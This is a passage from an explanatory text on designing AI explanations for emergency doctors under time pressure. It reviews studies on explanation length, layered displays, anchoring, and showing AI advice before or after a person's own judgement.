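A designer can shorten a finished explanation or train a model that needs less explaining. The usual way to train one is to limit its sparsity, the number of inputs or rules it uses. CORELS does this for rules by charging a penalty for each one. For a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, a common method minimizes

$$\sum_{j}\Big(y_j-\sum_i w_i x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

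Here y is the true outcome for patient j, x is the value of input i for that patient, and w is the input's weight. The first part measures the model's errors, and the second penalizes large weights. A higher λ sets more weights to exactly zero, which removes those inputs from the explanation.

λ controls the size of the weights, so a designer who sets it still doesn't know how many seconds the explanation will take. Two lists of rules with the same number of lines can also differ greatly in reading time if one of them introduces new concepts.

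Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured response times and used them to choose the model. Their method looks for the model M that maximizes

$$p(X\mid M)\,p(M)$$

The first factor is high for any model whose accuracy on the data X exceeds a threshold. The second depends on how quickly people can use the model:

$$p(M)\propto \text{average over cases } x \text{ of } \max\big(0,\;T_{\max}-T(x,M)\big)$$

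T(x, M) is the average time people take to work out what the model will predict for case x, and T_max is a cap on that time. With a cap of 30 seconds, a decision tree that doctors can follow in 12 seconds scores 18, and one that takes them 20 seconds scores 10. If both trees are accurate enough, the method selects the first.

Testing every candidate model on people would take far too long. Lage, Ross and colleagues trained 500 decision trees for each of several datasets and kept those above the accuracy threshold. They then gave people a short quiz on one tree. A statistical model used the response times to estimate how long people would take with similar trees and to choose a promising one for the next quiz. For neural networks, which are too complex for a person to follow, the method measures how long people take with a small tree that imitates the network near one case.

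The researchers ran ten rounds with machine learning researchers as participants, using data on mushrooms and incomes. Average response times fell to about the same level as for the best trees chosen by ordinary measures of simplicity. Practice didn't explain the improvement, because one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. The method led to a tree with few branching points and short paths for mushrooms, and to one with few inputs for incomes. A designer who had chosen one measure of simplicity in advance could have picked the wrong tree for one of the two tasks. The researchers also mention a case in which doctors preferred longer trees.

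A hospital could find time for such a test. Ten quizzes of eight questions, at 20 seconds a question, would take each doctor about 27 minutes. The hospital should test the doctors who will use the system, because Lage, Ross and colleagues found that response times varied too much among online workers for the method to be practical.

The choice of task matters more. A tree that asks only about lactate would be very quick to follow, so it would score well if it was accurate enough, but it would give the doctor nothing else to check. The method also allows other tasks, including finding errors. A hospital could measure how long doctors take to recognize a misleading sepsis alert and count each miss as a failure.

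Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, estimate reading effort from the contents of a chart, so that designers don't have to test each candidate on people. COGAM starts with a generalized additive model (GAM), which draws one curve for each input and adds up the values read from the curves. For example, a curve for lactate could stay flat up to 2 and then rise steeply. Fitting a GAM means finding the curves f that minimize

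$$\sum_j\Big(y_j-\sum_i f_i(x_{ij})\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i\int f_i''(t)^2\,dt$$

The first part again measures errors, and the second penalizes curves that bend a lot. COGAM fits many versions of the model, in which it leaves some inputs as curves, turns others into straight lines and removes the rest. It then estimates the cognitive load of each version, meaning the mental effort of reading it:

$$\text{load}\propto N_{\text{sections}}+1.83\,N_{\text{lines}}+0.69\,N_{\text{bars}}$$

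A section is a stretch of a curve between two turning points. The designer can show a straight-line relationship as its own graph or as a bar in a shared chart, and the bar is quicker to read. Twelve curves with four sections each have a load of 48, compared with less than 15 for three such curves and four bars. The program doesn't combine load and accuracy into one score, so the designer has to compare the versions and choose.

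Abdul and colleagues obtained the weights from the reading times of 305 online participants. Chart contents, together with the reader's age and memory of the chart, explained only about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time. Designers can therefore use the formula to rank charts roughly by reading time, but not to determine whether a particular chart can be read in 16 seconds.

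In the main experiment, participants saw a house-price model presented as a full GAM, a COGAM version or a sparse model with only bars. They read the COGAM version about as quickly as the sparse model, and faster than the full GAM. But when they had to work out how changing one input would affect the price, they did best with the full GAM and worst with the sparse model, which had the fewest elements.

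These participants had no deadline, and only about one in five applicants had passed the chart-reading test. COGAM's charts are also global explanations, which suit training better than bedside decisions.

### What a shortened list leaves out

When the model can't be made simpler, the designer usually shows only the largest feature attributions. Suppose the screen has room for three, but a smaller sepsis model uses seven inputs. For the man with the seizure, it gives these attributions on its own scale: lactate +0.9, pulse +0.6, normal blood pressure −0.5, breathing rate +0.4, age +0.3, white-cell count +0.2 and temperature +0.1. They add up to 3.0 if the signs are ignored, and their net effect is to raise the score by 2.0.

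| Attributions on the screen | Share of the 3.0 | Net push shown | Evidence against the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 100% | +2.0 | Blood pressure |
| The three largest (lactate, pulse, blood pressure) | 67% | +1.0 | Blood pressure |
| The three largest that support the alert (lactate, pulse, breathing rate) | 63% | +1.9 | None |

The three largest attributions account for two thirds of the total, ignoring sign, but only half of the net push. The three largest supporting attributions add up to 95% of the net push, but only because the omitted ones, −0.5 from blood pressure and +0.6 from the other three inputs, nearly cancel out. A designer who chose between these lists by how well they reproduced the score would pick the one that leaves out the evidence against the alert.

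A line for the remaining inputs, such as "4 others: +1.0" after the three largest, makes the figures add up to the correct total. But a single figure can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In the larger model, the 36 other inputs added 3 points to the man's score, but some could have added a total of 15 while others took away 12. Separate totals for increases and decreases would show this and take only a second or so longer to read.

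Size is not the only basis for grouping. The seizure could have raised the man's lactate, pulse and breathing rate, which together contribute +1.9. The other four inputs contribute only +0.1. The display could therefore have two lines:

- **A seizure could also explain:** lactate, pulse, breathing rate (+1.9)
- **Everything else:** +0.1

The first line uses a connection the doctor already knows. The totals include all seven attributions, and she can see at once that the model has almost no evidence for sepsis that is independent of the seizure. The figures are only a rough guide, because removing three inputs could change the contributions of the others.

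Some researchers have argued for longer explanations. Lage, Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, which found that people needed fairly complete explanations to understand accurately how a recommendation system worked. A doctor can gain that understanding in training. Lage, Chen and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations from a clinical system increased trust but led to overreliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented the overreliance but reduced trust.

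### Long explanations from language models

A language model can produce a fluent paragraph for every alert. It might write this one, which is invented:

> This patient has a high risk of sepsis. His lactate is raised at 3.4 mmol/L, which can mean that tissues are short of oxygen. His pulse and breathing rate are also raised, which is common in serious infection. His blood pressure is normal, but early sepsis often occurs without low blood pressure, so prompt blood cultures and antibiotics are advisable.

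The paragraph has 63 words and would take the doctor all of her 16 seconds. She has already seen the four readings in the man's own data, and the rest is general medicine that she knows. The paragraph also explains away the normal blood pressure and leaves out the seizure. A more useful explanation would be much shorter:

> Lactate, pulse and breathing rate caused most of this alert. A seizure can raise all three. Blood pressure normal. No urine result.

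These 22 words take less than six seconds, so she has about ten left to check them.

A long explanation takes longer to read and can also make people too confident in the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 online participants a question with a language model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly. The findings appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

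Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The researchers then had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Wording that matched the model's confidence helped. The researchers measured this confidence from the probability the model gave to its answer, and they put the wording at the start of the explanation. When confidence was low and the explanation opened by expressing doubt, participants' estimates came closer to the model's true accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A few words about uncertainty at the start could therefore improve the doctor's judgement more than another paragraph of reasons.

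Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had little besides the explanation to judge by. A doctor knows much more about sepsis, but may be in a similar position when she has no time to check a claim. The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but that doesn't stop readers from taking length as a sign of quality.

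*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) also found misplaced confidence among people who checked claims using a model's explanations, retrieved evidence or both. When they judged a claim wrongly, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spending longer did not make people noticeably more accurate overall. Among those who had only the model's explanation, longer times were associated with lower accuracy, perhaps because harder claims took longer. Spillner and colleagues found similar results for text explanations.

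A word limit alone isn't enough, because a model told to write 24 words may use them all on reasons for the alert. The designer should also specify the contents, such as the main reason, the strongest evidence against the alert and any missing test. If the order is fixed, a doctor who has seen many alerts will also know where to look.

### Layered display

A layered display shows a short explanation immediately and more detail on request. Vista did something similar when it expanded the panel for an engine that was probably faulty. The doctor might see the 22-word explanation first, then press a button to open the full list of attributions, the earlier lactate results and the time of each blood test.

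Layers let her spend more time on the alerts that need it. In the earlier example, she had eight minutes a shift to read the explanations of 30 alerts. If the first layer takes six seconds to read, she can read it for all 30 alerts in three minutes, then spend another 30 seconds on each of the ten most doubtful ones. When an ambulance is about to arrive, she still has only 16 seconds, so the first layer has to be enough by itself.

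Horvitz and Barry's approach implies that the first layer should show the doctor whatever is most likely to change her decision, even if its attribution is small. The seizure that could explain the lactate result matters more to her than the size of the lactate attribution. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first.

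Missing data belong there too, because a chart of attributions can hide them. If the urine test isn't back, the program may fill in a typical value, and the attribution will be close to zero, as it could be for an ordinary result. A doctor can read "No urine result" in about a second and know that the model's output doesn't rule out a urinary infection.

People in a hurry may never open a second layer. Indirect evidence for this is that Spillner and colleagues' participants often spent only a few seconds on explanations that were already on the screen. But people in the maze experiments gave up more pay for an explanation that was easy to check, so doctors might open a second layer more often if they expected a quick answer there. None of these experiments had a deadline, so the doctor with 90 seconds may be less willing than either group to spend time on an explanation.

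She is also least likely to open the second layer when she and the AI make the same mistake, so contrary evidence should go in the first. Suppose this evidence would change her decision in three of the 30 alerts, and she opens the second layer at random for one alert in five. On average, she would see the evidence for fewer than one of those three alerts if it were in the second layer. A line in the first layer that takes two seconds to read would add one minute a shift, and she could see it every time.

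The line should also come early, because interruptions are common. If a nurse calls the doctor away after four seconds, the doctor will have read about 16 words. She already knows from the recommendation that the model suspects sepsis, so a reason to doubt that conclusion is more useful to her than a third reason to believe it.

But if every alert carried a warning, doctors would soon ignore the warnings or start dismissing true alerts. The designer could set a threshold, for instance by showing contrary evidence only if its attribution is at least half as large as that of the strongest supporting evidence. The man's blood pressure would be shown, because its attribution is −0.5 and lactate's is +0.9. A known problem that reverses the advice, such as a spoiled blood sample, should be shown whatever its attribution.

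The system can also open the second layer without waiting for the doctor, for example when two measurements conflict or the score is close to the alert level. This saves her a decision and a click, but it puts more on the screen when she may have the least time to read it. The rule has to be selective enough that an expanded display still indicates an unusual case.

A second layer that doctors rarely open can still be useful to a review team, but the hospital should count it as help for doctors at the bedside only if they use it there. The hospital can check system logs to see how often doctors open it at each hour. If they open it on quiet nights but almost never on crowded evenings, any fact that could change an evening decision has to move to the first layer.

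## Showing the AI's advice before or after the person's own judgement

Even a good explanation can be shown at the wrong time. If the doctor sees the sepsis alert before she has looked at the man with the seizure, she may search his chart for signs of sepsis and stop when she finds some. If she looks at him first, she can compare the alert with her own opinion, but forming that opinion takes up part of her 90 seconds.

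Most systems use AI-before, which shows the recommendation and explanation from the start. With AI-after, the person gives a first answer without help, then sees the AI's advice and can change her answer. An on-request design shows the advice only when the person presses a button. A system can also switch between these designs from case to case, for instance by using AI-after only for difficult medical cases.

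With alerts, it is hard to get the doctor's own judgement first, because the alert itself reveals that the model has flagged the patient. A hospital could instead send a neutral prompt, such as "New results, please review", ask the doctor whether sepsis is likely, possible or unlikely, and only then show the score and the reasons. But she would soon learn what the prompt meant unless the system also sent it for patients without an alert, and those extra reviews would take time away from other patients.

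### Anchoring

Anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to AI advice, drawing on later research in psychology. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible, and they stop sooner when short of time. This can be a sensible way to save time, and it is harmful only when the AI is wrong and the person knows enough to have noticed.

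Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring with a modified form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. For the sepsis alert, it gives the odds that the doctor assigns to sepsis:

$$\frac{P(S\mid D,f)}{P(\bar S\mid D,f)}=\left(\frac{P(D\mid S)}{P(D\mid \bar S)}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{P(f\mid S)}{P(f\mid \bar S)}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{P(S)}{P(\bar S)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

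S means that the man has sepsis, S̄ that he doesn't, D is his data, and f is the AI's output. If all three exponents are 1, the formula is the ordinary Bayes' theorem. Anchoring on the AI raises β above 1. Confirmation bias raises γ above 1, meaning the person gives too much weight to what she believed beforehand.

Suppose the doctor starts with odds of 1 to 3 that her patient has sepsis. His readings are as likely after a seizure as with sepsis, so they don't change the odds. The alert is twice as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without, so it raises the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. If the doctor is anchored and β is 2, the alert multiplies the odds by four instead of two, and the probability becomes 57%. She now thinks sepsis is more likely than not, although she has the same evidence.

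The formula treats the patient's data and the AI's output as separate pieces of evidence, but a sepsis model uses the same lactate and pulse readings that the doctor sees in the chart. If the seizure explains those readings, the alert should get less weight than the formula gives it, even when β is 1.

To test whether more time reduces anchoring, Rastogi and colleagues trained 47 online participants to predict from a student's record whether the student would pass a class. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, showed its prediction from the start, and gave them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, so trained participants had good reason to reject the prediction they saw.

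Participants rejected these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The rate rose by about one percentage point for each extra second, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 points. For the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. The extra seconds seem to have helped people use what they knew without making them more likely to disagree with the AI in general.

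Experts also anchor on AI advice when they see it first. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs, with no time limit. Eleven saw the AI's advice before making their own judgement, and eight saw it afterwards. A red triangle marked each finding that the AI classified as present, meaning that its confidence score was at least 60%. The evidence for a finding at 61% is hardly stronger than for one at 59%, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at 60% must come mostly from the triangle. The jump was 24 percentage points when the radiologists saw the advice first and 11 when they saw it afterwards.

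Showing the AI's marks first had less effect on the radiologists when findings were critical. For findings that did not need immediate care, radiologists who had AI-before accepted the AI's marks 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had AI-after. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs a separate test. If the pattern holds for emergency doctors, they may anchor less on a sepsis alert than online participants do on a student's grades, but the radiologists had no time limit.

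### The alien prescription experiments

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues adapted the alien puzzles that Lage, Chen and colleagues had used to measure reading time. Participants played doctors who had to prescribe one medicine to each sick alien. The screen listed the alien's symptoms and a set of rules. For example, one rule was that an alien with brain fog also had broken bones, and another was that a thirsty, vomiting alien with broken bones could take vitamins.

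The best medicine matched the most symptoms and scored 1. Some aliens also had a second correct medicine that matched fewer symptoms and scored 0.5. A wrong medicine scored 0. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70. Its explanation named the intermediate symptom, such as broken bones, that led to the medicine. Participants could check this against the rules quite easily.

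Swaroop and colleagues assigned each participant to one of four designs: no AI, AI-before, AI-after, or a random mixture of the three. They created time pressure with two timers. One counted down the whole shift, and the other counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with ten seconds left and red at zero. In AI-after, the second timer then showed a suggested 20 seconds for reconsidering the first answer. The timers made participants feel hurried, but nothing happened to those who ran over, whereas a real deadline would have cut them off.

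In the first experiment, 159 people each worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. Swaroop and colleagues counted following a second-best recommendation, as well as a wrong one, as overreliance. With AI-before, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The design was also flawed, because people who started without timers sped up when the timers appeared and kept working fast after the timers had gone. Their later untimed shifts therefore did not show how people behave when they are not in a hurry.

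The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 new participants a single 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or with none.

| Design | Score, no timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Score, timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| AI-after | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
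| Mixture | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the three designs with AI did not differ significantly in score, time or overreliance. With timers, people who saw the AI's advice before making their own judgement were significantly faster than those who saw it afterwards, but they also followed significantly more of its poor recommendations. A designer who tested the two orders only without time pressure would not have found these differences.

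The timers reduced the average time by 35 seconds when people saw the AI's advice before making their own judgement (AI-before), but by only 24 seconds when they saw it afterwards (AI-after). This is probably because people who already have the AI's answer can skip most of the puzzle, while those in AI-after have to attempt it first.

Under time pressure, the scores were too close to tell apart, even though overreliance was 15 percentage points lower with AI-after than with AI-before. This is partly because only 40% of the recommendations were poor, and half of those were still worth 0.5. The lower overreliance would have raised the average score by only about 0.045, even if people had chosen the best medicine each time they resisted a poor recommendation. The measured difference was 0.02. People who reject bad advice may also choose another wrong medicine, or reject good advice elsewhere.

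### Cases per hour

The table applies the results of the second experiment to an hour of work under time pressure. A person completes about 88 cases with AI-before, at 41 seconds each, and about 65 with AI-after, at 55 seconds each.

| In one hour | AI-before | AI-after |
|---|---|---|
| Cases completed | 88 | 65 |
| Total score | 65 | 50 |
| Points lost through mistakes | 23 | 16 |
| Poor recommendations followed | 21 | 12 |

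If a queue sets the time limit, showing the AI's advice first does more good in total because it reaches 23 more patients, but it also produces more mistakes. If an unseen patient counts as zero, showing the advice first is still the better choice unless a point lost through a mistake does more than about twice as much harm as a point gained does good. The extra mistakes may be acceptable for a moderator with thousands of posts to review. In a hospital, it depends on the decision, since an unnecessary dose of antibiotics and a missed case of sepsis are very different mistakes.

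If the time limit depends on a single patient's condition, the number of cases per hour doesn't matter. A doctor with nobody else waiting can take an extra 14 seconds as long as her patient doesn't get noticeably worse in that time. AI-after then reduces her overreliance with almost no drawback, although the experiment does not show that her decisions would be more accurate overall.

The doctor with the sepsis alert has only one patient, but the ambulance gives her a fixed deadline. She has 16 seconds for the explanation, and AI-after could take 14 of them. It would take less if she formed her first judgement during the 45 seconds she already spends on the patient's own data. AI-after would then add only the time she needs to enter that judgement and reconsider it. The study with the aliens can't be used to estimate that time, because participants in both designs had the rules and symptoms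 on the same screen and nothing else to look up.

### When hurrying reduces reliance on the AI

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that whether people in a hurry follow the AI more depends on which part of the decision is short, although anchoring seems to imply that they always will. Participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated quantities. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers separately limited the time for observing and the time for the final decision.

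Giving participants less time for the final decision made them less likely to follow the AI. The effect of a shorter observation time differed between the tasks. Participants tended to keep their first answer.

These results are consistent with people anchoring on the first answer they have in mind, whether it came from the AI or from themselves. A hurried person would stay close to the AI's answer with AI-before, and would keep her own answer with AI-after if she had too little time to weigh the AI's suggestion. Time pressure would therefore cause overreliance with AI-before and underreliance with AI-after. This explanation is an inference from separate results, because no single experiment here tested it by shortening each phase in both designs.

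The veterinary radiologists held on to their first answers even without a time limit. Those who saw the AI's marks after making their own judgements changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI, although it was more accurate than they were on most measures. Seeing the marks afterwards made them better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice. On findings where experts usually agree, they were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the group that saw the marks first, and 94% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 96%. Showing the marks afterwards brought no overall gain because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong.

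The radiologists took about as long either way, averaging 191 seconds per image with AI-after and 189 with AI-before, which matches the untimed half of the second alien experiment. But individual radiologists' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a study of 19 radiologists could easily have missed a difference of 20 seconds. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the AI-before group may have considered the AI's advice more carefully. Radiologists in that group wanted a colleague's opinion on 11% of the findings that they reported but the AI had not marked, compared with 6% in the AI-after group.

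Time pressure in both phases does not always make people with AI-after rely on the AI less. In the second alien experiment, their overreliance was 36% without timers and 44% with them, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as a marginal increase. People who have rushed their first answer may trust it less and defer to the AI more readily. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which studied AI advice about the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, reports a small difference in the same direction. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), average reliance was 0.49 over 280 estimates without time pressure and 0.55 over 280 with it, while confidence hardly changed.

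That research also covers a mistake that showing the AI's advice afterwards cannot prevent. If a pathologist's first estimate is wrong and the AI is wrong in the same direction, the advice looks like independent confirmation. The same could happen to the emergency doctor if a spoiled blood sample led both her and the model to the same wrong answer. Giving her opinion first might even make her more certain, because she would then see the AI agree with it.

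### Making people think first

AI-after is what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts a quick judgement so that the person thinks about it. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are older examples from medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forcing functions with ordinary AI-before. In the first, participants got the advice only after giving their own answer. In the second, they had to click a button to see it. In the third, they saw a message that the AI was supposedly processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

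The 199 online participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, people who were simply shown its advice first followed it 64% of the time in choosing which ingredient to remove, compared with 48% for people given a forcing design.

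| Correct choice of ingredient to remove | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI-before | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

People with no AI did best on the meals where the AI was wrong, and the forcing designs recovered less than half of what people lost by seeing its wrong advice. The designs also brought no overall gain. If the AI is wrong about one meal in four, the improvement from 8% to 27% on those meals should have added nearly five points to the average, but the average rose by only one. This implies that people with a forcing design did about five points worse when the AI was right. As with the radiologists, the designs that protected people from bad advice also seem to have made them benefit less from good advice.

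Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but a doctor with 16 seconds could not use the one that imposes a 30-second wait. Pressing a button to see the advice takes about a second, and she can skip the advice when she is sure, although she might then miss a disagreement with the AI. Swaroop and colleagues did not test a button and leave open whether it would affect people in a hurry the same way AI-after does.

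Buçinca and colleagues' results also differ from those of the untimed alien experiment, in which AI-after did not significantly reduce overreliance. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the task. Nearly everyone has quick opinions about food, which a forcing design can interrupt, but participants had none about alien medicine and may have been thinking carefully from the start. Emergency doctors recognize many patients' conditions at a glance, so they are more like the people judging meals, at least when the condition is common.

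Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The people who liked and trusted their system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose the design its doctors preferred could therefore choose the one that misleads them most often.

The benefit depended on the person and the task. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort, as measured by a short questionnaire, chose both ingredients correctly on 11% of meals with a forcing design, up from 2% with AI-before. For other people, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved by about 20 percentage points on the easier task of choosing only what to remove. A forcing design may prompt people to think again without giving them the patience or knowledge to work out the full answer.

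### Giving more time to doubtful cases

If a person has limited time for many cases, she could let herself be anchored on the cases where the AI is probably right and spend the time she saves on the others. Rastogi and colleagues turn this into a rule. For a decision with two possible answers, the chance that the person is correct is

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{agree}\mid\text{AI right})\,p+\big[1-P(\text{agree}\mid\text{AI wrong})\big](1-p)$$

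where p is the probability that the AI is right. More time tends to lower both agreement rates, which helps on cases where the AI is wrong and does harm where it is right. In their first experiment, 15 extra seconds lowered agreement with the reversed predictions by 19 percentage points. Suppose it also lowered agreement with correct predictions by four points. If the AI has a 90% chance of being right, the extra time then costs 3.6 points of accuracy and gains only 1.9. If the chance is 60%, it costs 2.4 points and gains 7.6. With these figures, extra time is worthwhile only when p is below about 83%.

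Since nobody knows p for a particular case, the rule uses the AI's own confidence instead. It divides the cases into high and low confidence, gives each high-confidence case the minimum time, and shares out the rest:

$$t_{\max}\,q+t_{\min}\,(1-q)=\frac{T}{N}$$

Here q is the share of low-confidence cases, T the total time and N the number of cases. Rastogi and colleagues prove that this division is the best of its kind, provided that more time never reduces accuracy on low-confidence cases and never improves it on high-confidence ones. The layered display divided the emergency doctor's eight minutes a shift in much the same way, giving most alerts six seconds and each of the ten most doubtful 36.

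They tested the rule on 479 people, using the same student records. Participants saw ten facts about each student, and the AI saw only seven of them. Under the rule, participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Other groups had about 18 seconds every time, or either 10 or 25 seconds at random.

Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group with AI, and 62% among people working without it, who always had 25 seconds. The rule made a difference only on cases where the AI was both wrong and unsure, and only when the screen also told participants whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Participants who saw this information were right in 43.8% of these cases, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI. People without the AI were right in 61.8% of them, so most of the loss from anchoring remained. Because no group saw the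 AI's confidence without also having its time adjusted, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

Adjusting the time without explaining why seems to have made participants slightly less likely to agree with the AI on high-confidence cases. They agreed with it in 84% of these cases, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that people who had extra time only for the AI's least certain predictions came to think it was worse than it was. A hospital that expands the display for doubtful alerts should therefore state the reason on the screen, for instance with "Low confidence: check the sample times".

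### Adapting the display to the person and the case

Swaroop and colleagues looked for signs that different people need different designs. They split participants into two halves by how often they had followed the AI's poor recommendations, and compared AI-before with AI-after within the timed group that had seen a mixture of designs. For the half more prone to overreliance, AI-after raised the average score on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, though it took longer. On easy puzzles, it only slowed them down. The other half scored about the same on hard puzzles with both designs and were faster with AI-before.

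The researchers call this analysis exploratory and report no significance test for the rise from 55% to 70%. The more reliant half of the group had only about 23 of its roughly 46 people. Sorting people by their mistakes and then comparing their scores is also somewhat circular. In a related analysis, Swaroop and colleagues addressed this by sorting people on the first half of the session and scoring them on the second. Under time pressure, the less reliant people still did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the more reliant people did not beat the AI.

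That analysis suggests a system could learn how each person uses advice and adapt to them. It would have to learn this while the person is under time pressure, because in the first alien experiment, behaviour in a timed opening shift predicted who would over-rely later, but behaviour in an untimed one did not. Personality questionnaires, including one on how much people enjoy mental effort, were not significant predictors. In a hospital, the system would need many cases with known outcomes before it could tell which doctors follow wrong alerts, and doctors may object to being treated as gullible.

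Adapting to the case requires less information about the doctor. Swaroop and colleagues describe a system by Noti and Chen that gave advice on predicting re-offending only when, based on past data, the AI was more likely to be right than the person. Accuracy improved, and Ma and colleagues found similar results for predicting incomes. But people may rely more heavily on advice that they see less often. In the untimed alien experiment, people who saw the AI's advice first only some of the time followed its poor recommendations significantly more than people who always saw it first. The researchers found no such increase when people were under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

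The main objection to all these schemes is that the system has to predict its own errors. If it could do so perfectly, it could correct them, and there would be no need to adapt. In practice, it relies on a confidence score, which has to be well calibrated, so that the AI is right in about 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. Rastogi and colleagues recommend leaving some time for every case because the confidence may be wrong.

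The next table shows how much this matters. It covers 100 hypothetical cases, 40 of them with poor recommendations, as in the alien puzzles. The times and overreliance rates are those Swaroop and colleagues measured under time pressure, but the ways of choosing cases are invented.

| Which cases get AI-after | Poor recommendations among them | Poor recommendations followed | Average seconds per case |
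|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 41 |
| Half, with good confidence scores | 30 | 19 | 48 |
| Half, at random | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Half, with misleading confidence scores | 10 | 22 | 48 |
| All | 40 | 18 | 55 |

Using good confidence scores to choose which cases get AI-after gives nearly the same result as using AI-after for every case, and takes seven seconds less. But it prevents only one or two more mistakes per 100 cases than choosing at random, and using misleading scores is worse than choosing at random. The benefit of good scores would be larger if AI-after helps people as much on hard cases as the exploratory result suggests.

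Confidence scores work badly in cases like the spoiled blood sample. The model treats the false lactate reading as genuine, so it may assign high confidence to its high score. An adaptive display would then show the alert immediately, giving the doctor the least time to question it in a case where she most needs to.

Defenders of adaptation can reply that the decision to slow someone down need not depend on the model's confidence. A separate program can learn from past outcomes that alerts are often wrong after a seizure, even if the model assigns high confidence to each one. The system could also slow the doctor down whenever the large model's result differs from that of a short point score. But like the automatic check on a sample's age, these methods can miss problems nobody has foreseen.

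A hospital could look for such problems by using AI-after for a small random share of alerts on quiet shifts, when the extra seconds do little harm. The doctors' first answers would show how well they judge these patients without the AI. If the doctors were often right about a type of case that the model often got wrong, the hospital would have reason to use AI-after for those cases on busy shifts too, or to get a better model.

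## Testing explanations under realistic time limits

A hospital can test whether the explanation it has chosen for its sepsis alerts improves doctors' decisions by giving its own emergency doctors realistic cases under their usual time limit. Some doctors would see the alert's recommendation with the explanation, and others would see the recommendation alone. The hospital would then compare how often each group was right, how long they took, how often they followed wrong recommendations and how often they rejected right ones.

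### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose each group decides 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right in 80 of them. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 84 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 40% |
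| Right recommendations rejected | 5% | 10% |

Both groups make 84 correct decisions, so a test that measured only accuracy would find no effect. But the doctors with explanations follow four fewer wrong recommendations and reject four more right ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

If the AI advises whether patients can safely go home, following a wrong recommendation could be much worse than keeping a healthy patient overnight. Suppose following a wrong recommendation counts as five units of harm and rejecting a good one counts as one unit. Total harm is 64 units without explanations (12 × 5 + 4) and 48 with them (8 × 5 + 8), so the explanations are worth having.

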